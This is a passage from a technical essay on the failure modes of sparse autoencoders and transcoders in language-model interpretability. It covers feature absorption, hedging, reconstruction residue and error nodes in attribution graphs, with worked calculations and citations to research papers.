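Both dictionaries use the S latent alone for other S words, so the penalty is lower for the merged version, as it was for the combined "blue square" latent. For the S latent to be inactive on "short", its encoder direction must be p − c instead of p. The dot product of p − c with the activation is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so it looks correct even though the latent fails to activate on "short".

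Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that training can reach it by small steps. In their proof, the S latent's encoder is p − δc, and δ rises from 0 to 1. If all dictionary directions have length one, the sum of strengths on "short" is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41, while the reconstruction stays perfect throughout.

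They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features at right angles. It recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. The features were one-dimensional, additive and sparse, so the linear sparse feature model was exactly true of these activations. The SAE still learned the wrong dictionary in this case, despite having a latent for each feature.

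Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active, correcting the merged latent. With the specific feature also present, general feature strengths of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75 produced latent strengths of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. Absorption was milder when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no penalty on strength, also showed absorption, because merging two features frees a latent for something else.

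### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every token. Chanin and colleagues used first letters. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word, a task the model does well. For each letter they trained a probe, a linear classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best indicates the letter. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The probes classified letters better than the latents in every SAE.

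One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activated instead. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect. The network was therefore using information about the letter S that the dictionary had encoded in the "short" latent.

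The "short" latent's direction had a dot product of only 0.12 with the probe's direction. The calculation above predicts this value if the rest of the word's content is eight times as strong as the letter feature. In that case, merging reduces the sum of strengths from 9 to 8.06, which removes almost all of the S latent's contribution to the penalty. Someone who compared only the directions could easily overlook the absorption.

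Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if none of the main latents for its letter activate and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest ablation effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

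It also fails in Gemma's later layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will write the answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, avoids this problem by measuring each latent's contribution along the probe's direction, without ablation. This works at every layer but loses some causal evidence.

Absorption may be unusually severe for first letters, because every word is a specific instance of the general category of words starting with its first letter. The absorption rate also varied widely between letters. The test shows that absorption occurs in real dictionaries, but the measured rates may not carry over to other concepts.

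### One latent for two features

Hedging needs no sparsity penalty at all. Suppose that an SAE has a single latent and the network has two features, f₁ and f₂, at right angles. Whenever f₁ is active at strength 1, f₂ joins it half the time at the same strength, and f₂ never occurs alone. If the latent points at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, the average squared error is

½ sin²θ + ½(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term comes from inputs with f₁ alone and the second from inputs with both features. A latent that points exactly along f₁ has an error of 0.5. The error reaches its minimum of 0.19 where tan 2θ = 2, at an angle of about 32 degrees. The SAE therefore reconstructs the activations much better with a direction that matches neither feature.

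Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent SAEs on several such cases. In one, f₂ was active 20% of the time that f₁ was. The same calculation gives an angle of 13 degrees, meaning the latent contains about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁. The trained SAE had roughly that mixture. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because f₂ never occurred alone, so including it did not make the latent active more often.

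When f₂ could occur alone but was more common alongside f₁, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent mixed in a negative amount of f₂ however strong the penalty was.

A language model's true features are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training both it and a copy without the new latents, and compared the original latents in the two. If an original latent had included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose some of that direction once the feature has its own latent. They subtracted the change expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in small dictionaries but still present with 65,536 latents, the largest dictionary they tested.

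In one example, a new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. This fits the explanation well, though it is a single case.

Smaller dictionaries cause more hedging and larger ones cause more absorption, so researchers can't avoid both problems by changing the dictionary's size.

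### A sparsity limit that is too low

A large dictionary can still hedge if it is limited to too few active latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with artificial activations in which an average of two out of five features were active. An SAE limited to an average of two active latents found the features exactly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8. During training, each latent took on positive amounts of features that tended to occur with its own feature and negative amounts of features that tended not to.

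In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 active, a limit of 5 corrupted every latent. A limit of 18 also caused errors but left many latents correct. With the limit at 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained dictionary had 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved, for an idealized SAE, that whenever some inputs have more active features than the limit allows, small changes to the correct dictionary can reduce the error, so training will move away from that dictionary.

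This undermines the usual practice of ranking SAE designs by reconstruction at equal sparsity. If the limit on active features is too low, a design that found the network's true features would score worse than one that mixed them.

To find a better limit, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the directions in a dictionary overlap on average, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the artificial tests, the overlap was smallest at the correct limit. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and SAEs with close to that number also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Most of the public SAEs they checked use fewer than 100 active latents.

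The evidence against very low limits is stronger than the evidence for 200 in particular. The overlap sometimes hardly changes over a wide range of limits. In the earlier tests on Gemma Scope, the latents detected first letters best when about 25 to 100 were active, depending on the layer, and the best number differed between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that one limit can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

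### Nested dictionaries and what they trade away

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which has 2,048 latents. Each group must reconstruct every activation using only its own latents, and training minimizes the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

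Suppose the S latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. The small group's squared error on "short" is then 1 if the S latent is active, because only c is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption now increases the small group's error, so training no longer favours it.

With an average of 40 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It was also better at isolating concepts for removal. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. These drawbacks are modest relative to the improvement, at least for someone who wants general latents without exceptions.

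The less visible drawback is hedging, which arises because the smallest group is in effect a small dictionary. The group's error falls further if its S latent leans towards c, just as the single latent leaned towards f₂. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption pushes the S latent's encoder away from c, while hedging pushes it towards c. They gave the errors of the smaller groups less weight so that the two effects would cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, this recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B it improved several measures and kept absorption low, but no single weighting can suit every pair of features.

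Researchers are still looking for a better remedy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of features into the SAE and tests it on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts and includes partial absorption. These changes make the test more demanding, but researchers still need to know in advance which concept to look for. Barez and colleagues still list absorption among the failure modes of SAEs.

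### Chosen idealizations and artefacts of fitting

Researchers choose the sparsity penalty, and someone who allows 32 active latents while believing that the network has 300 active features is idealizing in Weisberg's sense. But researchers did not choose to make the "starts with S" latent exclude "short". The fitting procedure produced that error, and they discovered it afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues describe such faults as "artifacts of myopic training objectives".

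Scientists can state a chosen idealization before they use the model and ask whether it affects the result, but a user may mistake an unstated artefact of fitting for a discovery about the network. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, similarly distinguish limits on detail that arise when a network is trained from limits that an analysis tool imposes, such as sparsity and dictionary size. They argue that the tool's limits should be consistent with the network's own.

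Absorption is now common knowledge, so a researcher who still trains a standard SAE arguably accepts it deliberately. The researcher could also state the false assumption that the network uses the encoding with the smallest sum of strengths. This would count as an idealization, but the researcher still would not know which latents have exceptions or what the exceptions are.

The usual checks don't reveal absorption or hedging. Absorption leaves the reconstruction error unchanged and hedging reduces it. Researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and for the S latent these would all be S words. They would notice the problem only by examining S words that don't activate the latent. Ablating the S latent on "short", where it is inactive, would have no effect, so researchers could conclude that the network doesn't use the letter there. Both errors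 change which inputs a feature seems to detect, so they distort the supposed difference-makers themselves, as Rice warned.

### How far a known mechanism helps

A distortion isn't necessarily a serious problem if we know what causes it. Bright stars in Hubble telescope photographs have four spikes because light spreads as it passes the struts that hold one of the mirrors. Astronomers can predict the spikes from the shape of the telescope, so they don't mistake them for parts of the star. If researchers understand how SAEs distort features, perhaps they can correct for the distortions too.

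This works best for shrinkage. For a single latent, they can add λ/2 back to its strength. If two latents are active and their directions have a dot product of g, the best-fitting strengths are each too low by

(λ/2)/(1 + g)

With λ at 0.4, the correction is 0.2 for directions at right angles and about 0.13 for directions with a dot product g of 0.5. Researchers know λ and can calculate g from the dictionary. But a feature too weak to overcome the penalty has a latent strength of zero, as an absent feature does, so no formula can tell the two apart.

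When the features are known, we can predict hedging, as the match between the 13-degree calculation and the trained SAE shows. Inferring the features from a trained SAE is harder, because a direction 32 degrees from f₁ could be a mixture or a real feature, and we can't tell which from the direction alone. Adding latents and checking whether the old ones change can expose a mixture, but only if the new latents learn the missing feature.

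Absorption creates a mismatch in the general latent, whose encoder includes −c while its decoder does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest in *A is for Absorption* that researchers might use this mismatch to detect absorption and recover the hierarchy of features, though they note that it could have other causes. *SAEBench* describes absorption as often unpredictable. The theory explains why larger and sparser dictionaries have more absorption, but researchers still have to search for the particular exceptions.

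One could also try to correct for absorption by reading the feature along the S latent's decoder direction. The dot product of this direction with the activation p + c is 1, so the reading would detect the S in "short" even when the latent is inactive. But in a real network, it would also pick up the interference from other active features that the sparse encoder was meant to remove. The reading will also be wrong if hedging has tilted the direction. A probe trained on labelled examples gives a more reliable direction, but anyone with enough labelled examples to train one can detect the concept without the dictionary.

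## Which deviations may be ignored

Every dictionary leaves a residue, and anyone who reasons from its latents alone ignores that residue. One can defend this by arguing that the residue is small, that it has no structure and so contains nothing to learn, or that it does not affect whatever needs explaining. A residue that passes one of these tests may fail the others.

A kitchen scale illustrates the difference. If it always reads 5 grams too high, the error is small for a kilogram of flour but too large for 7 grams of yeast. This error is structured, but it cancels when the cook subtracts one reading from another. If the scale instead varies at random by about 5 grams, the error has no structure, and the cook can average it out over many readings. But it makes any single weighing of the yeast unreliable, and subtraction doesn't cancel it.

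### Small compared with what

FVU compares squared lengths, so the error can be larger than the explained variance suggests. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.15 explains 85% of the variance, but the typical length of its error is the square root of 0.15, or about 39%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. Reducing the error to a tenth of that distance would require an FVU of 0.01.

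Even a very low FVU can mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found this in language models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. In the middle layers of these models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at certain tokens. Early layers produce these massive activations, which draw attention heads towards those tokens. Because the activations are so large, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most.

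Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Squared errors in directions at right angles add up, so the total FVU is a weighted average of the FVU along PC1 and the FVU in all the other directions:

FVU = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(rest)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That leaves

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

In GPT-2, w₁ is 0.97, so the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1 is about 33 times the reported one. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves about 13% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model do explain 99.96% of the total variance, but this figure mostly measures how well they reproduce a single number, the activation's coordinate along PC1. Outside PC1, they leave 33% of the variance unexplained, and the typical error is 57% as long as the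 typical deviation.

PC1 also distorts judgments about which latents matter. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and lies entirely along PC1. One latent that points along PC1 can reproduce it with a strength of 100. Two latents that point 30 degrees to either side can do so with strengths of about 58 each, because their sideways parts cancel. Ablating one of the pair halves the length along PC1 and creates a sideways error of about 29. TopK training does not penalize strength, so it favours neither solution, and different training runs can produce different solutions.

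Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating each one harmed the network's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. For the top latents in four models, removing only the sideways part caused 88–100% of the damage, which suggests that most of their apparent importance came from broken cancellation. A large ablation effect can therefore come from how the dictionary happened to divide a signal, so it is weaker evidence that the latent is a difference-maker.

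Their fix keeps PC1 out of the dictionary by subtracting it from each activation, training the SAE on what remains, and adding it back before the network continues. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Without retraining the dictionary, researchers can get a similar result by excluding latents that partly align with PC1 (at most 4% of those in use) from the ranking. Adding a penalty on strength also works, because the pair of slanted latents needs a total strength of 115, compared with 100 for the single latent.

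However, substantial error remains after the fix. The original SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and the fix reduced that error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Not every dictionary has the problem. For Gemma Scope, the error outside PC1 is typically only a few per cent higher than the reported error. For Qwen Scope, a public collection for Qwen models, it is about 99 times as high, but nearly all of the gap disappears after removing the roughly 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. A reported FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes and how the researchers scaled the activations.

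### Predictable residue

An SAE always gives the same output for the same activation, so the activation completely determines the residue. The residue is therefore not random in the strict sense, and calling it noise can only mean that no simple rule predicts it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried the simplest kind of rule, a linear formula that predicts the residue from the activation. They fitted it for public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On activations not used for the fit, it accounted for between 15% and 72% of the residue's variance, depending on the SAE. Another linear formula predicted the residue's squared length much better, accounting for between 70% and 95% of its variation in most layers. The errors of small SAEs also predicted those of larger ones, and were mostly high on the same tokens.

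If an SAE ignores a whole subspace, the residue there is the activation's component in that subspace, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues suspect this accounts for much of the result. Shrinkage could also make the residue predictable, but then the predicted residue would point in almost the same direction as the activation. The cosine between the two was only about 0.5, so shrinkage is at most part of the explanation.

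This structure in the residue counts against dismissing it as noise. But it is encouraging for those who defend linear sparse features as a Galilean idealization, because a better method might correct a predictable error.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the part of the error that the linear formula misses stayed roughly the same size as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, while the predictable part shrank. In other layers, the missed part fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger dictionary would add are mostly in the predictable part.

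They began this work because of an earlier result from OpenAI. When researchers there plotted reconstruction error against the number of latents, n, the best fit had the form

error = c + a × n^(−b)

where a, b and c are fitted numbers. As n grows, the second term vanishes and c remains, which suggests that no dictionary of this kind could remove all the error. The OpenAI researchers speculated that activations contain a dense component, such as noise, that a few latents can't capture.

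But c comes from extrapolation. Suppose that four dictionaries, each ten times as large as the last, have errors of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125. A rule with a floor of c = 0.10, in which each step halves the distance to the floor, fits exactly. A rule with no floor, in which each step removes a quarter of the error, gives 0.30, 0.225, 0.17 and 0.127. After three more steps, the first rule predicts 0.103 and the second 0.053. Whether we infer a floor therefore depends on fairly small differences within the measured range.

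The error floor also differs from the nonlinear part of the residue. In Engels and colleagues' fit, the floor was higher than the nonlinear part, so some linearly predictable error would remain even with a very large dictionary. Shi and colleagues likewise separate predictable structure in the residue from a fitted limit on the error.

Engels and colleagues tested in several ways whether the two parts of the residue differ in kind. They trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the activation, although it should be easy to predict if that part were a sum of nearly perpendicular features. A more powerful way of choosing the latents'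 strengths reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. These results all suggest that the two parts differ, but the small gap between 59% and 54% suggests that both contain missing features and something else, in different proportions.

A residue can also be highly regular even when a linear formula predicts it poorly. In the earlier example, a dictionary covers a circular feature with 18 directions, each covering 20 degrees. The error is zero where the circle crosses one of these directions and grows towards the boundary with the next, so anyone who knows the 18 directions can predict it exactly. Yet the best linear formula accounts for only about 1% of its variance. Curved features are therefore one possible source of the nonlinear part, and a linear formula's poor fit doesn't show that this part is noise.

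Later work has clarified the linear part of the residue more than the nonlinear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-9B using SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller residue, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. General-purpose SAEs left more linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have captured. This fits the idea that the linear part consists largely of features that a general dictionary has no room for.

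Engels and colleagues had also suggested giving SAEs a small dense channel for subspaces that are hard to describe sparsely. Delisle and Tan's treatment of PC1 is a one-dimensional channel of this kind. But PC1 probably doesn't explain the earlier findings, since Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, and massive activations are often concentrated at the first token.

Some of the structure in the residue may come from the dictionary's training objective rather than from the network. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, including conditions on which features it can leave in the residue. Real SAEs met these conditions on their own training data but failed them increasingly on less similar data, so researchers can't assume that the residue will look the same on different kinds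 of text.

### Harm and the choice of baseline

The structure of the residue was a poor guide to its effect on the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the residue back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. The nonlinear part, which looks more like noise, mattered about as much for its size as the part that looks like missing features.

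The size of a deviation can also be a poor guide to whether it may be ignored. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the area around one high-variance direction. Changing the activation along that direction, at any token after the first, barely affected the output. Another SAE, trained mainly to preserve the network's output, used two latents for the same area. An error along such a direction would raise the FVU considerably but have almost no effect on the output.

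Experiments on GPT-2 had shown that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the network's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This made the residue seem unusually harmful, but Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the comparison was unfair. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary.

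Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and the network responds to only 100 of them. On average, a random direction has 13% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An error that lies entirely within them will therefore do far more harm than a random error of the same length, even if nothing else about it is unusual.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore tried two other baselines. One moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, and the other moved it along the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and correlations as real ones. They avoided an earlier baseline that subtracted the original activation, because this removes whatever the activation represents and is especially disruptive. Compared with the new baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked extreme. In layer 6 their average effect was nearly the same as that of the artificial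 differences, though the match varied considerably between layers.

This settles whether SAE errors are peculiar, at least for GPT-2, but it doesn't make them safe to ignore. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features. An error that does as much harm as such a difference therefore matters about as much as a change in what the network represents. To justify ignoring SAE errors, researchers would need to show that the errors do much less harm than these differences.

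Some evidence suggests that networks tolerate small errors. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated real activations in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateau. If a reconstruction stayed within the plateau around a real activation, the residue could be ignored. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack the plateaus that surround real ones. An activation made only of latents may therefore be more sensitive to small changes than the real activation it replaces.

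The residue can even make a network worse at its task. *Prisma* (2025) reports that inserting SAE reconstructions into some layers of the image models CLIP and DINO lowered their loss, perhaps because the SAE had removed noise. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model. The SAE's reconstruction error was 0.24, nearly twice that of a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents, but the network predicted the next token better with the reconstructions than with its original activations. The proposed explanation is that the SAE drops directions that don't help with prediction.

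Whether such a residue is safe to ignore depends on what needs explaining. The improved predictions in *ScopeSAE* also differed far more from the original network's predictions than the TopK SAE's did. That difference may be acceptable when the goal is to learn which information is useful for predicting text, but it is a serious defect when the goal is to explain why this network gave a wrong answer, since the reconstruction might give the right one.

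### Deviations as evidence

In the history of astronomy, deviations were often more useful than agreement. George Smith's *Closing the Loop* describes how Newton and his successors learned about the solar system by studying how planets departed from their calculated orbits.

Smith defines a Newtonian idealization as an approximation that, according to a theory, would hold exactly in circumstances one can specify. For example, a planet would follow a fixed ellipse, according to Newton's theory, if the only force on it were an inverse-square pull towards the Sun. Newton knew that no planet does this. But if the theory is right, any systematic departure from the ellipse must come from something the calculation left out. Subtracting the calculated motion from the observed motion therefore reveals smaller patterns that larger ones had hidden. Smith calls these smaller patterns second-order phenomena.

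By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about 120 seconds of arc from its calculated position. Jupiter and Saturn disturb its motion by more than that, so astronomers could see the discrepancy clearly only after accounting for both planets. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams used the discrepancy to infer where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers looked there and found Neptune. More often, discrepancies came from a known detail whose influence nobody had appreciated. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained a fluctuation in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn with a period of nearly 900 years, which depends partly on their orbits being slightly off-centre.

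This method has two requirements. First, the theory must imply that deviations come from the world and not from the calculation. Smith contrasts this with curve-fitting, where a discrepancy may just as easily come from the mathematical form chosen for the curve. By about 1680 astronomers had seven methods of calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, so accuracy alone could not show which to prefer. Second, the proposed source must have other effects that researchers can check. Neptune was visible through a telescope and also disturbed Saturn. Newton considered the Earth's magnetism as a possible cause of the half of the Moon's orbital turning that his theory did not account for, but he didn't use that gap to infer the magnetism's strength.

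Sparse dictionaries do not meet the first requirement. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on artificial activations built from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, for which the linear sparse feature model was exactly true. SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance and found only three of the directions to within a reasonable tolerance. About a third of the variance was left as residue even though the data contained only sparse linear features. So when a dictionary for a real network leaves a residue, researchers have to rule out the fit as the source before they can infer that the network contains something else, as astronomers had to rule out errors in their calculations.

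Delisle and Tan come closest to Smith's pattern. They noticed that the most important latents were the least reproducible and traced this to massive activations, which other researchers had already identified for unrelated reasons. They could also check further consequences of this source. The problem was worst in models where PC1 dominated, and absent from the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance. In an image model, adding extra tokens that absorb the massive activations nearly closed the gap between the total error and the error outside PC1. Removing PC1 also exposed a large remaining error, much as accounting for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn exposed the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit. But they mainly explained why this error had been hidden, and most of it still has no known source.

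Engels and colleagues found regularities in the residue that need explaining, but they did not identify what produces its nonlinear part. The most promising candidate is curved features, which were found in plots of activations for chosen concepts such as years and colours, not by studying the residue. If curved features produce some of it, a dictionary that includes the curve for years should leave less nonlinear residue on tokens that refer to years, with little change elsewhere. Adding that part of the residue back to an ordinary dictionary's reconstruction should also improve the network's predictions about dates more than its other predictions.

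## Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the network's output on a single prompt. Its error nodes represent the part of the network's activations that the feature dictionary doesn't capture. Researchers can use them to keep this part in the model and label it as unexplained instead of ignoring it.

Marks and colleagues included error terms alongside the SAE latents in their sparse feature circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) later developed the version that subsequent studies have mostly followed, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

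### Building the graph

In each layer of a transformer, the attention heads are followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Most of these neurons are polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder to replace them. The transcoder uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation rather than describing the result. Like SAE latents, its features may not match anything the network uses.

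They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the strengths of the layer 1 features and D₁₃ contains the directions they add to layer 3.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose errors grow from layer to layer. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

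To follow the network more closely on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the numbers by which its normalization steps divide the activations. They then freeze both at the recorded values. These were the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next, so each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Node s contributes

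aₛ × wₛₜ

to node t, where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the weight between them on this prompt. This makes the edges exact, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, whereas the faster methods for earlier feature circuits only estimated them.

The last step is to add back the residue at each layer and token,

e = y − ŷ

where y is the true MLP output. Since ŷ + e equals y by definition, all of the local replacement model's activations and outputs match the original exactly.

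In one example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for writing D, A and G, which in turn promote the output.

### Why error nodes have no inputs

An error node influences later nodes because their input is a running total that includes the error e. The network computes e from the prompt, but the error node has no incoming edges because researchers find e by subtraction, which doesn't show how it depends on earlier features. Anyone tracing the output back through the graph therefore has to stop on reaching an error node.

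Ameisen and colleagues could still identify interesting mechanisms in most of their examples, but not in a disguised request for malware, written with odd spelling and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the request, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph did not show what had activated the refusal features. Hanna and colleagues likewise warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of the influence in it comes from error nodes.

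### A graph with three features

The share of influence that comes from error is easy to calculate for a small graph. Suppose that a graph has one node for the prompt, three features, one error node and an output:

| Node | Incoming contributions | Share from error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 from the prompt | 0% |
| Feature B | 1.5 from A, 0.5 from error | 25% |
| Feature C | 1 from the prompt, 1 from error | 50% |
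| Output | 3 from B, −1 from C, 1 from error | 20% |

The method ignores signs and divides each node's inputs by their total. B therefore accounts for 60% of the output's input, C for 20% and the error node for 20%. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the error node has three paths to the output:

- directly: 0.20
- through B: 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15
- through C: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

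Altogether, 45% of the influence on the output comes from error and 55% from the prompt. For large graphs, researchers put the shares in a matrix W and compute the influence of all paths at once as W + W² + W³ + …, which equals (I − W)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

The replacement score is the fraction of influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error node, which is 0.55 here. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the fraction of each node's input that does not come from error and averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output. If the output has a weight of 1, the weights of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.20, and the score is

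(1 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.5) ÷ 2.25 = 0.80

If we walk backwards from the output, choosing each step with a probability equal to its share, the replacement score is the chance of ending at the prompt. The walk takes 2.25 steps on average, and each step has on average a 20% chance of ending at the error node. The completeness score is 1 minus that average chance, or 0.8. A long chain of features can therefore have a high completeness score and a low replacement score.

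Both scores ignore signs, so neither measures net effect. Deleting the error node would lower the output from 3 to 1.75. If its direct contribution were −0.25 instead of 1, its effects along the three paths would cancel, so deleting it would not change the output, but it would still account for 35% of the influence.

### Scores for real networks

For one prompt about contacting a patent examiner, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On a different prompt, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step has a 20% chance of ending in error, 60% of the influence is left after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7, so shorter paths could account for much of the difference in replacement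 scores.

Those shorter paths may not exist in the network. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the network strengthens the signal step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works. A graph can therefore have a higher replacement score but be less faithful to the mechanism.

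Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, provide newer averages. They trained four types of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers, and scored each on the same 100 prompts:

| Type of transcoder | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.322 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, with the same number in every layer | 360 | 0.276 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
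| BatchTopK, across layers | 289 | 0.290 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK, across layers | 360 | 0.271 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

So even with the best of these, 38% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes. The prompts were only ones on which the network predicted the next token correctly, and the scores may be lower for its mistakes. A lower FVU doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score. JumpReLU has the highest FVU but the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

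The graphs people read leave out more, because Ameisen and colleagues usually remove the least influential nodes and count them as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

The scores help locate failures. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact stored in a network's weights but kept the transcoder trained on the original network. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unchanged facts. The error nodes thus showed where the transcoder no longer fitted the network, but not what the network was now doing there.

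### What frozen attention hides

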